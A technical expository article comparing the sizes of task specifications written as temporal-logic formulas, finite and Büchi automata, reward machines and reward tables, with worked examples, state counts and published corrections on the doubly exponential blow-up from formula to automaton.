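# The size of task specifications: temporal formulas, automata and reward tables compared

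## Formulas, automata and reward tables, and how their sizes are measured

A task specification describes what counts as completing a task, precisely enough for a program to check a run of events against it. Engineers write specifications to verify hardware and software, to set goals for planning programs, and to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A specification can be a formula of temporal logic, which states conditions on what happens and in what order. It can also be a finite automaton, which processes the events one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, the last of which determines whether the run succeeded. A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs a reward at every step. A reward table has no states of its own and lists one number for each action the agent can take in each situation.

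One can often write the same task in several of these forms, and the lengths can differ greatly. One formula defined below has about sixty symbols when it covers seven yes/no facts, but no computer could store the smallest deterministic automaton for the same task. For other tasks, the automaton is short and every formula is long. These gaps may matter to people who check specifications, agents that learn from them, and algorithms that infer them from examples. Comparing sizes requires exact definitions of the forms and a decision about what to count.

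### Labels and traces

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses an office gridworld in which an agent moves one cell at a time in the four compass directions. The agent picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee cell, delivers it by stepping on the office cell, and breaks any decoration it steps on. The first task is to deliver coffee to the office without breaking anything.

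A proposition is a statement that is either true or false at a given moment. The examples here use three: c (the agent is at the coffee), o (it is at the office) and d (it is on a decoration). A label is the set of propositions true at one moment, and a trace is a sequence of labels. An agent that starts in an empty cell, fetches coffee, crosses another empty cell and reaches the office produces the trace {}, {c}, {}, {o}.

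With n propositions there are 2ⁿ possible labels, so this task has eight, though fewer may occur. Toro Icarte and colleagues use eight propositions for the whole office, which allows 256 labels, but the agent meets only nine, including the empty label, because each marked cell carries a single mark. Someone has to write the labelling function, which turns raw facts about the environment, such as coordinates, into labels.

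### Temporal formulas

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds operators for time to ordinary propositional logic. Computer scientists first used it to specify concurrent programs. Its formulas consist of propositions, the constant true, "not" (¬), "and" (∧), and two temporal operators, X ("next") and U ("until"). Whether a formula holds depends on the moment i at which one evaluates it:

- a proposition p holds at i if p belongs to the label at i;
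- ¬φ holds at i if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds at i if both parts do;
- X φ holds at i if there is a moment i+1 and φ holds there;
- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some moment j, at or after i, and φ holds at every moment from i up to but excluding j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at moment 0. The usual abbreviations are "or" (∨), "if and only if" (↔), F φ for true U φ ("eventually φ"), and G φ for ¬F ¬φ ("always φ"). The coffee task becomes

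¬d U (c ∧ ¬d ∧ X(¬d U (o ∧ ¬d)))

That is, the agent avoids decorations until it reaches the coffee, and from the next moment avoids them until it reaches the office. The trace above satisfies this formula, but the trace {}, {c}, {d}, {o} does not.

LTL was originally defined over infinite traces. The same syntax interpreted over finite, non-empty traces is called LTLf. A finite trace has a last moment, where X φ is false for every φ. At that moment ¬X φ is true and X ¬φ is false, although the two are equivalent on infinite traces. The formula ¬X true, abbreviated "last", therefore holds only at the last moment. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show how a formula's meaning can change between the two settings. G F φ requires φ to hold infinitely often on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace both it and F G φ require only that φ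 hold at the last moment.

### Automata and reward machines

A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) has a finite set of states, some of them initial and some accepting, and transitions between states, each on a particular label. Several transitions may leave the same state on the same label. The automaton accepts a finite trace if at least one way of following the transitions ends in an accepting state. For the property "the second-to-last label contains c", three states suffice. The automaton starts in state 1 and can stay there on any label. On a label containing c, it can instead move to state 2. From state 2, any label leads to state 3, which is accepting and has no outgoing transitions. A run that leaves state 1 too early gets stuck, and one that leaves too late ends in state 2, but the automaton accepts the trace if one run can move to state 2 on the second-to-last label.

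A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has one initial state and exactly one transition for each state and label, so each trace has a single run. A DFA for the same property needs four states, one for each combination of "c was in the latest label" and "c was in the label before it". The coffee task also takes four states: no coffee yet, coffee in hand, delivered, and failed.

In an alternating automaton, a transition may lead to a combination of states. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues give the example q₂ ∨ (q₃ ∧ q₄) in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Here the automaton accepts the rest of the trace if it would accept it from q₂, or from both q₃ and q₄. A Büchi automaton runs on infinite traces and accepts when some run visits accepting states infinitely often. A two-state Büchi automaton for G F c moves to its accepting state after each label that contains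 c and to the other state after any other label.

A reward machine is a DFA that outputs a number, the reward, on each transition. For the coffee task, Toro Icarte and colleagues give a machine that outputs 1 on the transition from "coffee in hand" to the end of the episode, taken when the agent reaches the office, and 0 otherwise. Because the reward is attached to the transition, success and failure can share one terminal state, so the machine needs three states instead of the DFA's four. Any task that ends at the moment of success can be translated this way. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) assigns a reward of 1 to transitions that enter an accepting state and 0 to all others.

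Toro Icarte and colleagues call this kind of machine "simple". In their general definition, each state can output a whole reward function over the environment's states and actions. A general machine with a single state can therefore express any reward function that depends only on the current step, however long that function is to write out. If size were measured by counting states, every reward table would have size one.

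### Reward tables

The standard reward function in reinforcement learning is Markov, meaning that it ignores history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) allows it to depend on the state, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state. A reward table lists the values of such a function, with a separate entry for each state and action.

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, use an office grid of 15 by 11 cells. With four moves, a reward table with one entry per cell and move has 165 × 4 = 660 entries. If the reward may also depend on the next state, the count rises to 165 × 4 × 165 = 108,900, and nearly all of these entries are for transitions that cannot occur. Neither table can express the coffee task, because the agent's cell does not determine whether it has coffee. Adding one bit to the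 state to record this doubles the smaller table to 1,320 entries. A table for any task that requires memory needs a state enlarged in this way, with the number of environment states multiplied by the number of memory states.

A table is long because it must list every entry separately, even when entries share structure. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes a robot's environment of 400 states in which the full transition matrix for one action has 160,000 entries, while a description that treats each feature of the state separately has 66. This example concerns the robot's movements, not its rewards, but one could compress many reward tables just as well. The result would no longer be a table.

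### Which tasks the forms have in common

The lengths of two descriptions can be compared only where both exist. LTLf formulas have exactly the power of first-order logic over finite sequences, as De Giacomo and Vardi recall, so they are less expressive than finite automata. For example, a two-state DFA recognises the traces of even length, but no LTLf formula defines them. The automata that correspond to LTL and LTLf are the counter-free ones. Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert (2022), in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*, define an automaton as counter-free if, whenever reading a word several times over leads from a state back to itself, reading it once does so too. The even-length automaton violates this condition because reading a label twice returns it to its starting state and reading it once does not.

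Pure-past formulas use operators such as "yesterday" and "once" in place of X and F, and are evaluated at the end of the trace. They define exactly the same properties as LTLf formulas, so the two logics can differ only in how long a formula they need for a given property. Automata can also define properties that LTLf cannot, such as "even length", so the comparison between formulas and automata covers only the properties that LTLf can express.

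Reward machines are more expressive than LTLf in the same way as DFAs. They can also assign different amounts of reward to different histories, whereas a formula is only true or false, but they cannot keep an unlimited count of the agent's visits to a state.

### What to count

The obvious measure of a formula is its number of symbols, which is the number of nodes in its syntax tree. Boker and colleagues call this the length. They reserve "size" for the number of nodes when identical sub-formulas appear only once and every use points to the same copy. The length can be much larger than the size. For example, let φ₀ = p and let each φₖ₊₁ be φₖ ∧ X φₖ. Written out as a tree, φ₁₀ has 3,070 symbols; with shared parts it has 21. But φ₁₀ holds exactly when p is true at the first eleven moments, and p ∧ X(p ∧ X(…)) expresses that in 31 symbols. A claim that a property needs long formulas must therefore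 be about the shortest formula that expresses it.

The size of an automaton is usually measured by its number of states or its number of transitions. Gruber and Holzer (2014), in *From Finite Automata to Regular Expressions and Back*, note that the number of transitions in a DFA is the number of states times the number of letters in the alphabet. For an alphabet of fixed size, the two measures differ only by a constant factor. In task specifications, however, the letters are labels, and n propositions give 2ⁿ labels, so an automaton that lists its transitions one by one is exponentially long in n even if it has only two states.

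A house with n lamps and the task "at some moment all the lamps are on" illustrates the effect. The formula F(p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ) has 2n symbols. The DFA has two states, "waiting" and "done". For the reward table, suppose the environment's state is the set of lamps that are on, each action flips one lamp, and the table gives a reward of 1 for the flip that lights the last dark lamp.

| What one counts | For n lamps | n = 3 | n = 10 |
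|---|---|---|---|
| Formula: symbols | 2n | 6 | 20 |
| DFA: states | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DFA: transitions, one per state and label | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 16 | 2,048 |
| DFA: edges that carry a condition | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DFA: symbols in those conditions | 4n | 12 | 40 |
| DFA: nodes in a shared decision diagram | n + 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Reward table: entries | n·2ⁿ | 24 | 10,240 |

The same automaton is smaller than the formula if we count its states, but exponentially larger if we count its transitions. If we count the symbols in its conditions, the two sizes are within a factor of two of each other.

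The fourth and fifth rows of the table describe the usual drawing, in which an edge carries a propositional formula and stands for every label that satisfies it. The edge from "waiting" to "done" carries p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ, and the loop on "waiting" carries its negation. Merging edges this way leaves fewer edges but longer conditions. Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles (2021), in *Inferring Symbolic Automata*, therefore measure an automaton by three numbers: its states, the largest number of transitions leaving any state, and the size of the largest condition. Allowing only simple conditions, meaning conjunctions of propositions and their negations, can increase the number of transitions by a factor exponential in the size of the conditions. The size of a condition also depends on how it is written. In one of their examples, over whole numbers, "between 0 and 50 or between 100 and 200, and also between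 20 and 60" has size 5, while the equivalent "between 20 and 50" has size 1.

The sixth row comes from software practice. A decision diagram tests one proposition at a time and lets branches that lead to the same outcome share nodes. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) describes automata that store all their transitions in one such diagram, so two states with the same outgoing transitions point to the same node. *Deterministic Suffix-reading Automata* (2025) discusses another measure, which adds the number of states, the number of edges and the lengths of the edge labels.

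Another measure of size is the number of bits needed to write an automaton down. *Weight-Reducing Turing Machines* (2021) puts this at the order of alphabet × states × log(states) for a DFA, because each entry in the transition list has to identify a state. For an NFA it is alphabet × states², because each entry has to record whether each state is reachable. For ten lamps, the DFA's transition list takes 2,048 bits, one for each transition.

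Lower bounds on the number of states still hold under most of these changes. If every DFA for a task needs 2ⁿ states, any notation that lists the states one by one has at least that length, however it writes the conditions on the edges. A claim that an automaton is small depends more on the measure, since an automaton with two states can have 2,048 transitions. Where the gap is doubly exponential, it makes little difference whether states or transitions are counted, because a DFA with 2^(2ⁿ) states over 2ⁿ labels has 2^(2ⁿ + n) transitions, which is still doubly exponential.

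Notations that do not list their states can be much smaller than those that do. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues let one reward machine call another as a subroutine, and they prove that an equivalent machine without calls can need exponentially more states and edges. No measure in the table covers the labelling function. Krug and Neider object that the user has to program this function for each environment, and that a reward machine cannot reward arrival at a particular cell unless the function emits an event for that cell. In their own variant, the conditions on the edges refer directly to coordinates, which removes the labelling function but moves some of its length into the conditions.

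### What "exponentially more succinct" means

Researchers usually state the comparison in terms of families of properties, one for each n. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL*, use the following definition, which carries over from logics to automata once one has fixed a measure. A formalism A can be exponentially more succinct than B if there is a family of properties L₁, L₂, L₃, … such that

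- for every n, some description of Lₙ in A has size O(n), that is, at most a constant times n; and
- for every n, all descriptions of Lₙ in B have size 2^Ω(n), that is, at least 2 to the power of a constant times n.

One family of properties is enough to satisfy the definition, which places no condition on other properties. Translating an LTLf formula to a DFA can cause doubly exponential growth, but *DeepDFA* (2026) reports that the DFA is often quite small in practice. Both can be true because the doubly exponential growth is for the worst formulas, not the ones people tend to write.

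Two formalisms can each be exponentially more succinct than the other, on different families of properties. Artale and colleagues prove this for LTLf and the pure-past logic. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) points out the same pattern over infinite traces for LTL and a logic built from pure-past formulas. These two are equally expressive, but computing a strategy that guarantees the formula takes exponentially less time for one of them. Succinctness alone therefore does not determine how much computation a formalism requires.

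The constants matter when n is small. A lower bound of 2^(n/100) is exponential, but it equals only 2 when n is 100. Only an explicit count shows whether a gap matters at n = 3 or n = 10.

Read strictly, the definition of Artale and colleagues fixes one set of propositions for the whole family, while the families in their proofs add a proposition each time n increases by one. This is the natural way to scale up a task with many features, and it does not affect their conclusions about formulas. But it brings back the 2ⁿ labels, so an exponential gap for an automaton with explicit transitions may come from the alphabet alone.

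### Two tasks to compare by

Two families from Artale and colleagues' proofs make good test cases. Both use propositions p₁, …, pₙ, and n = 3 is large enough to be interesting. For example, p₁ could mean that the kitchen light is on, p₂ that the front door is locked, and p₃ that the heating is on, with one label per hour.

A trace satisfies the repeat-of-last task if its final label also occurred at an earlier moment, as when the house ends the day in a condition it was in before. A trace satisfies the repeat-of-first task if its first label occurs again later. A trace satisfies one task exactly when its reversal satisfies the other. The trace {p₁}, {p₂, p₃}, {}, {p₂, p₃} satisfies repeat-of-last, because its final label occurred at moment 1, but not repeat-of-first, because {p₁} does not occur again. A trace of length one satisfies neither.

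The repeat-of-last task has a short LTLf formula:

F(X true ∧ ⋀ᵢ (pᵢ ↔ X F(last ∧ pᵢ)))

The conjunction runs over i = 1, …, n. At any moment of the trace, F(last ∧ pᵢ) holds exactly when pᵢ is in the final label. Each biconditional therefore compares pᵢ now with pᵢ at the end, and the outer F requires a moment when all n pairs of values agree. In the example this happens at moment 1, where p₁ is false and p₂ and p₃ are true, as in the final label.

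Artale and colleagues print the formula without "X true", and that version accepts too many traces. For example, it should reject the trace {p₁}, {} because the two labels differ. But at the final moment every pᵢ is false, and every X F(…) is also false because there is no next moment, so all n biconditionals hold and the formula accepts the trace. The same happens on every trace that ends in an empty label. The conjunct "X true" restricts the search to moments that have a successor. In this trace that leaves only moment 0, where p₁ is true but the final label lacks it, so the corrected formula rejects the trace. The correction doesn't affect their argument, because the formula still grows in proportion to n.

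Each biconditional has 7 symbols, counting ↔ and "last" as one each. The n conjunctions that join the biconditionals to "X true" add n, and F, X and true add 3, for a total of 8n + 3. That is 27 symbols for n = 3 and 83 for n = 10. For n = 3, storing repeated parts once reduces the count from 27 to 22. Without that sharing, writing "last" as ¬X true raises the count from 27 to 33, while replacing each ↔ with "both or neither" instead raises it to 57.

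## From a formula to an automaton: one exponential, then a second

A program can check an LTLf formula against a complete finite trace without an automaton. It works backwards from the last moment, recording which sub-formulas hold at each moment, in time proportional to the length of the trace times the length of the formula. A robot or monitoring program receives the labels from first to last and may need a verdict after each one, so people translate the formula into a deterministic automaton, which reads the labels in that order.

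The standard translation first turns the formula into an alternating automaton of about the same size. It then turns that automaton into an NFA, which can be exponentially larger, and the NFA into a DFA, which can be exponentially larger again.

### Splitting a formula into present and future

X φ is already a condition on the rest of the trace. Each of the other temporal operators splits into a condition on the current label and a condition on the rest:

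- F φ holds if φ holds now, or if F φ holds at the next moment;
- G φ holds if φ holds now and, unless the trace ends here, G φ holds at the next moment;
- φ U ψ holds if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next moment.

Repeatedly applying these rules only produces conditions on the future that are sub-formulas of the original, joined by "and" and "or". An alternating automaton therefore needs only one state for each sub-formula, plus one for its negation where the formula uses it. Its transitions combine these states using the "and" and "or" from the rules. Boker, Kupferman and Rosenberg, in *Alternation Removal in Büchi Automata*, describe this step as simple and free of blow-up, and note that the only cycles in the resulting automata are loops from a state to itself. For example, the state for F φ can lead back to itself or on to φ, but φ never leads back to F φ.

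In the coffee task, let α be the whole formula and β the part that applies after the coffee, ¬d U (o ∧ ¬d). The label {} leaves both α and β unchanged, and {d} makes both false. The label {c} turns α into α ∨ β, because the rest of the trace can either satisfy β, using this coffee, or satisfy α with a later one. The label {c} leaves β unchanged, and {o} makes β true. After the successive labels of the trace {}, {c}, {}, {o}, the condition on the rest of the trace is α, α ∨ β, α ∨ β and true.

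For the repeat-of-last task, the alternating automaton has 2n + 2 states. One state waits for the earlier moment. For each i, there is a state for "the final label contains pᵢ" and another for "the final label lacks pᵢ". The remaining state accepts only if no label follows. On reading a label a, the automaton can either stay in the waiting state or impose all n conditions that together describe a. With n = 3 and the label {p₂, p₃}, the conditions are that the final label lacks p₁, contains p₂ and contains p₃. The automaton stays small because it checks the n conditions separately, so it doesn't need a state for each possible label.

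### The first exponential: sets of conditions

An alternating automaton can have many states active at once, but a run of an NFA is in only one state at a time, so each NFA state must represent the whole set of active states. Where the alternating automaton has an "or", the NFA has several transitions to choose from. An alternating automaton with m states has 2ᵐ sets of states, so the NFA can be exponentially larger.

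For the repeat-of-last task, most of these sets are useless, and only 2ⁿ + 2 remain: the waiting state alone, the 2ⁿ sets of n conditions that each describe one complete label, and the final state alone. On reading a label a, the resulting NFA can stay in the waiting state or move to a state that stands for a. It can stay there on any label, and on another a it may move to the accepting state, which has no outgoing transitions. On the trace {p₁}, {p₂, p₃}, {}, {p₂, p₃}, the accepting run leaves the waiting state at moment 1, stays put at moment 2 and reaches the accepting state at moment 3. Computer scientists say the NFA "guesses" the earlier moment, since nothing at moment 1 indicates that {p₂, p₃} will come back.

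No NFA for this task is smaller. Suppose we cut each of the 2ⁿ traces of the form a, a in the middle, then add one such trace cut before its first label and another cut after its last. An accepting run is in some state at each of these 2ⁿ + 2 cuts. If two cuts shared a state, the automaton would also accept both traces made by swapping the parts after the cuts. But at least one of these traces would consist of two different labels, a single label or no labels, and none of those satisfies the task.

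The same growth occurs in a simpler task, where a robot has to bring n items in any order and pᵢ holds when it delivers item i. The formula F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ has 3n − 1 symbols. The automaton must keep track of which of the 2ⁿ possible sets of items is still missing. Cichoń, Czubak and Jasiński, in *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas*, prove that no Büchi automaton for this formula has fewer than 2ⁿ states. The proof exchanges halves of traces, as above. For every set A of items, consider a trace whose first label is A and whose second label contains exactly the other items. If the automaton had fewer than 2ⁿ states, two different sets A and B would lead to the same state after the first label. One of the sets, say B, contains an item that the other lacks. The automaton would then accept A followed by the items not in B, although the robot never delivers that item.

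Ten items need 29 symbols and 1,024 states, and twenty need 59 symbols and 1,048,576 states. If each errand has two steps, such as fetching and then delivering a parcel, the formula F(p₁ ∧ F q₁) ∧ … ∧ F(pₙ ∧ F qₙ) has 6n − 1 symbols. The minimum is then 3ⁿ states, because each errand can be untouched, half done or finished. Ten such errands take 59,049 states.

Requiring each item to be delivered infinitely often, instead of just once, makes the automaton much smaller. The formula GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₙ has 4n − 1 symbols, more than the formula for single deliveries, but Cichoń and colleagues prove that its smallest Büchi automaton has only n + 1 states. The automaton waits for p₁, then for p₂, and so on up to pₙ, passes through an accepting state and starts again. It can ignore an item that arrives out of turn because, on any trace that satisfies the formula, the same item will arrive again later.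 In the single-delivery task, an ignored item might never come back. For twenty items, the minimal automaton has 21 states for repeated deliveries and 1,048,576 for single deliveries.

On finite traces, where GF pᵢ concerns only the last moment, the contrast is sharper still, and a two-state DFA suffices for any n.

Infinite traces complicate the second stage, because an automaton must not postpone F p forever, and you can't tell from the set of pending conditions whether it is doing so. The usual remedy is the breakpoint construction, which Miyano and Hayashi introduced in 1984. It stores a second set, a subset of the first, that holds the conditions on which the automaton still has to make progress. Each of the m alternating states is then in neither set, in the first only, or in both, which gives 3ᵐ combinations. Boker, Kupferman and Rosenberg, who discuss this construction, prove that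 some alternating Büchi automata need at least 3ᵐ/6 states after this stage. The automata that come from LTL formulas are easier, because their only cycles are self-loops. For these, Gastin and Oddoux found that it is enough to check the conditions in the second set one at a time, which takes m·2ᵐ states.

### The second exponential: sets of sets

A DFA cannot guess. For the repeat-of-last task it has to be ready for any label to turn out to be the final one, and two facts about the trace so far determine what it must do:

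- the set S of labels that have occurred;
- whether the latest label had already occurred before it.

The second fact decides whether the trace satisfies the task now. The first decides which labels would satisfy it at the next moment.

Let N = 2ⁿ be the number of labels. There are 2^N − 1 non-empty sets S, and each can occur with either answer to the second question. A trace that lists each label of S once ends in a new label, and repeating one of those labels makes it end in an old one. Before the first label, S is empty and there is only one case. The total is 2(2^N − 1) + 1 = 2^(N+1) − 1 = 2^(2ⁿ+1) − 1 states.

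No DFA for this task has fewer states. Suppose two traces lead to the same state. If the latest label is a repeat in only one of them, the DFA accepts both or rejects both, so it is wrong about one. If a label a has occurred in only one of them, appending a to both leaves the DFA in the same state for both, but only one of the longer traces satisfies the task.

A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the trace so far satisfies the task needs about half as many states. It gives rewards on transitions, so it can compare each incoming label with S as it reads the label, without storing the result in a state. One state for each set S, including the empty set, is enough, for a total of 2^(2ⁿ) states.

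| n | Formula, symbols | Alternating automaton, states | NFA, states | DFA, states | Reward machine, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 | 6 | 6 | 31 | 16 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 10 | 511 | 256 |
| 4 | 35 | 10 | 18 | 131,071 | 65,536 |

For n = 5, the formula has 43 symbols and the DFA has 8,589,934,591 states. For n = 7, the case mentioned at the start, the formula has 59 symbols and the DFA has about 6.8 × 10³⁸ states.

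The subset construction is the general method for turning an NFA into a DFA. Each DFA state is the set of NFA states that runs on the input so far could have reached, so an NFA with m states gives at most 2ᵐ DFA states. For the repeat-of-last NFA, each set contains the waiting state, one state for each label seen, and the accepting state if the latest label is a repeat. These sets are exactly the 2^(2ⁿ+1) − 1 cases counted above, so the construction already yields the smallest DFA.

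The second exponential does not always appear. For "bring n items in any order", the current set of missing items and the next label determine the new set, so the automaton with 2ⁿ states is already deterministic.

One can also build a deterministic automaton from the formula in a single step, using the condition that remains to be satisfied as the state. In the coffee task the reachable conditions are α, α ∨ β, true and false, which correspond to "no coffee yet", "coffee in hand", "delivered" and "failed", the four states of the DFA in the previous section. In *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, Sickert, Esparza and colleagues build part of their automata this way and bound the number of states. Every reachable condition combines temporal sub-formulas of the original with "and" and "or". If one treats the n sub-formulas as unrelated yes/no variables, each combination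 is a Boolean function of n variables, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. The two exponentials are the same as in the three-stage route, because a Boolean function is a set of truth assignments and each assignment is a set of sub-formulas, which makes each state a set of sets.

The translator may never stop unless it recognises when two combinations define the same function. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* gives the example φ = (G a) W (G b), where W is a weaker "until" that also holds if its left side holds forever. Reading a label that contains both a and b turns φ into G b ∨ (G a ∧ φ). Reading the same label again turns that into G b ∨ (G a ∧ (G b ∨ (G a ∧ φ))), and the expression keeps growing although its meaning no longer changes. Treating G a, G b and φ as variables shows that the last two expressions are equivalent.

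### Upper and lower bounds

An LTL formula of length n has a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with at most 2^O(n) states. On infinite traces, the subset construction is not enough to make this automaton deterministic, and deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula. Translators therefore use deterministic automata with richer acceptance conditions. Safra's construction turns a Büchi automaton with m states into a deterministic Rabin automaton with 2^O(m log m) states. A Rabin automaton's acceptance condition depends on which states recur forever and which do not. With m = 2^O(n), log m is only O(n), so the total is still 2^(2^O(n)). The same bound holds for LTLf and DFAs.

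LTLf formulas can reach this bound. In the repeat-of-last task, the formula grows in proportion to n, while the DFA has more than 2^(2ⁿ) states. However, one of the exponentials could come from the 2ⁿ different labels. Researchers working on infinite traces address this objection by spelling the labels out letter by letter.

Kupferman and Vardi (2005), in *From Linear Time to Branching Time*, proved a doubly exponential lower bound using only four letters, a, b, # and $. A trace consists of blocks of n letters, each an a or a b, separated by #, followed by a single $, one more block, and # forever. It belongs to the language if the block after the $ also occurred before it. A deterministic Büchi automaton needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, because on reaching the $ it must have recorded which of the 2ⁿ possible blocks have occurred.

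The formula for this language has length O(n²), because it uses i nested X operators to compare the i-th letters of two blocks, and 1 + 2 + … + n grows as n²/2. For a formula of length m, n is therefore about √m, so the lower bound on the automaton's size is only 2^(2^Ω(√m)) states, which left a gap below the upper bound.

Kupferman and Rosenberg, in *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata*, closed this gap by writing each letter's position into the trace. In their first version, a binary code for the position precedes each letter, so the block abba becomes 00a 01b 10b 11a. To compare the third letters of two blocks, the formula requires the same letter after the code 10 in both. Each comparison takes O(log n) symbols, and the whole formula takes O(n log n). The alphabet has six letters for every n.

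Their second version puts the position into the letter, using letters a₁, b₁, …, aₙ, bₙ. The comparison for position i becomes "aᵢ here and aᵢ again after the $, or the same with bᵢ", which has a fixed length. The whole formula therefore has length O(n), and the lower bound is 2^(2^Ω(n)).

The letters are propositions, so the formula must also state that only one of them holds at a time. Excluding every pair of letters explicitly would take on the order of n² symbols, and the formula's length would no longer be linear. Kupferman and Rosenberg instead list only a linear number of exclusions and rely on the format of the blocks to rule out the other pairs. For example, suppose n = 8 and a₂ and b₅ hold at the same moment. Then b₅ requires a # four moments later, and a₂ requires a letter with index 6 at that later moment. The formula explicitly excludes a # together with such a letter, so a₂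 and b₅ cannot hold together.

The lower bound follows as it did for repeat-of-last. For each set of blocks, take the trace that lists them and then has a $. If the automaton had fewer than 2^(2ⁿ) states, the traces for two different sets would lead to the same state. If a block that belongs to only one of the sets were then appended to both traces, the automaton would give both the same verdict, and one verdict would be wrong.

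These results do not quite settle the question for alphabets of fixed size. For formulas of length m over six letters, the lower bound is 2^(2^Ω(m / log m)), slightly less than the upper bound. Kupferman and Rosenberg suspect that this lower bound may be tight, and that a better translation could exploit the small alphabet.

### Corrections and actual sizes

Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) found errors in that paper's formulas when they added both families to Spot, a widely used software library for temporal formulas and automata. The most serious error is in the clause that compares the blocks, which requires, roughly, that after some # the letters match until the next #. As printed, two # in a row satisfy this, because the stretch of letters between them is empty. Every trace in the required format ends in # forever, so the clause excluded none of them, and an automaton with a number of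 states proportional to n could have checked the rest of the formula. The correction requires that the first # is not immediately followed by another #.

The linear version also had an "and" where it should have had an "or". The printed clause required each letter to match at all n positions at once, but each letter has only one position. The repairs add only a few symbols, so the theorem still holds, with the same lengths O(n log n) and O(n).

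With the corrected formulas, Tourneur and Duret-Lutz computed the smallest deterministic Büchi automata for small n:

| n | Sets of blocks, 2^(2ⁿ) | Formula of length O(n²) | Formula of length O(n log n) | Formula of length O(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 19 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 106 | 147 | 82 |
| 3 | 256 | 3,057 | 6,206 | 2,240 |
| 4 | 65,536 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |

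These automata are several times larger than the lower bound because they must also track how much of the current block has gone by. For the O(n) formula with n = 2, one can count the 82 states by hand:

- 1 initial state;
- 16 states after a #, one for each set of the four possible blocks;
- 31 states after the first letter of a block, which is 16 sets times 2 letters, minus 1 because the letter no longer matters once all four blocks have occurred;
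- 15 states after the second letter, when the set can no longer be empty;
- 15 states after the $;
- 3 states after the first letter of the final block, one for each non-empty set of second letters that would complete a match;
- 1 state for the endless # at the end.

The same method gives 12 states for n = 1 and 2,240 for n = 3, matching the computed sizes. For n = 4 it gives 1,040,814.

### Why limited guessing does not remove the second exponential

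The second exponential comes from eliminating guesses, so one could try to keep some of them. An ordinary nondeterministic automaton causes trouble in a random environment, because whether a guess is right may depend on chance events that have not happened yet. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton is a compromise with two parts, and a run can move from the first to the second but never back. The second part is deterministic and contains all the accepting transitions, so an accepting run can guess only during a finite prefix of the trace.

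The construction by Sickert and colleagues limits the guessing further. The first part deterministically tracks the condition that remains to be satisfied. At some point the run jumps to the second part, and the jump is a guess about which sub-formulas of the form G ψ hold from then on. The second part replaces those sub-formulas with true and the other G sub-formulas with false, and checks that the guess was right. Sickert and colleagues prove that these automata give the exact probability that a random system satisfies a formula, using the same algorithm as for deterministic automata.

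For some tasks this does save an exponential. If a trace has to satisfy repeat-of-last just once, the automaton can guess the repeated label in its first part and confirm it in its second, using roughly as many states as the NFA, 2ⁿ + 2. Kini and Viswanathan proved more generally that formulas with no "until" inside a G have limit-deterministic automata of singly exponential size, although deterministic automata for them can still be doubly exponential.

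To make the guessing useless, the formula has to make the task recur forever. Sickert and colleagues use a version of the block language with infinitely many rounds. Each round starts with a marker, lists some blocks, and ends with a $ and a copy of one of them. An accepting run must move to the deterministic part after finitely many rounds. From then on, the automaton cannot guess which block will be copied, so it has to record the full set in every round.

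The proof has to rule out that the automaton uses several states for the same set in different rounds, with each state accepting only some of the possible copies. For each non-empty set of blocks, Sickert and colleagues construct a long sequence of rounds that list this set, in which each member is the copy in turn. They repeat the rounds more often than the automaton has states, so some state after the $ must recur. The proof shows that a single state has to accept every member of the set as the next block. It can't accept any other block, so different sets need different states. The formula has length O(n²) and the smallest limit-deterministic automaton has at least 2^(2ⁿ) states. The lower bound is therefore doubly exponential in the formula's length, but with a square root in the exponent, as in Kupferman and Vardi's bound.

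For some purposes, such as computing a controller that satisfies the formula whatever its environment does, the automaton must not guess at all. *From linear temporal logic and limit-deterministic Büchi automata to deterministic parity automata* (Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) translates limit-deterministic automata into deterministic parity automata. A parity automaton has a number on each transition and accepts if the smallest number that recurs forever is even. The translation adds one exponential, so a naive combination with the step from LTL would give three. The paper avoids this by using the formulas attached to the states to show that the deterministic automaton does not have to track all of the first automaton's runs, which keeps the combined size doubly exponential.

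### Sizes of automata for formulas people use

Sickert and colleagues also ran five translation programs on 359 formulas, which other researchers had collected from the literature and supplemented with random ones. Each program had 5 minutes and 4 GB of memory per formula.

| Program | Kind of automaton | Total states | Formulas not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| ltl3ba, then conversion | limit-deterministic | 55,444 | 3 |
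| Spot, then conversion | limit-deterministic | 29,559 | 0 |
| ltl2ldba (their own) | limit-deterministic | 9,518 | 2 |
| ltl2dstar | deterministic Rabin | 382,350 | 1 |
| Rabinizer | deterministic Rabin | 10,616 | 2 |

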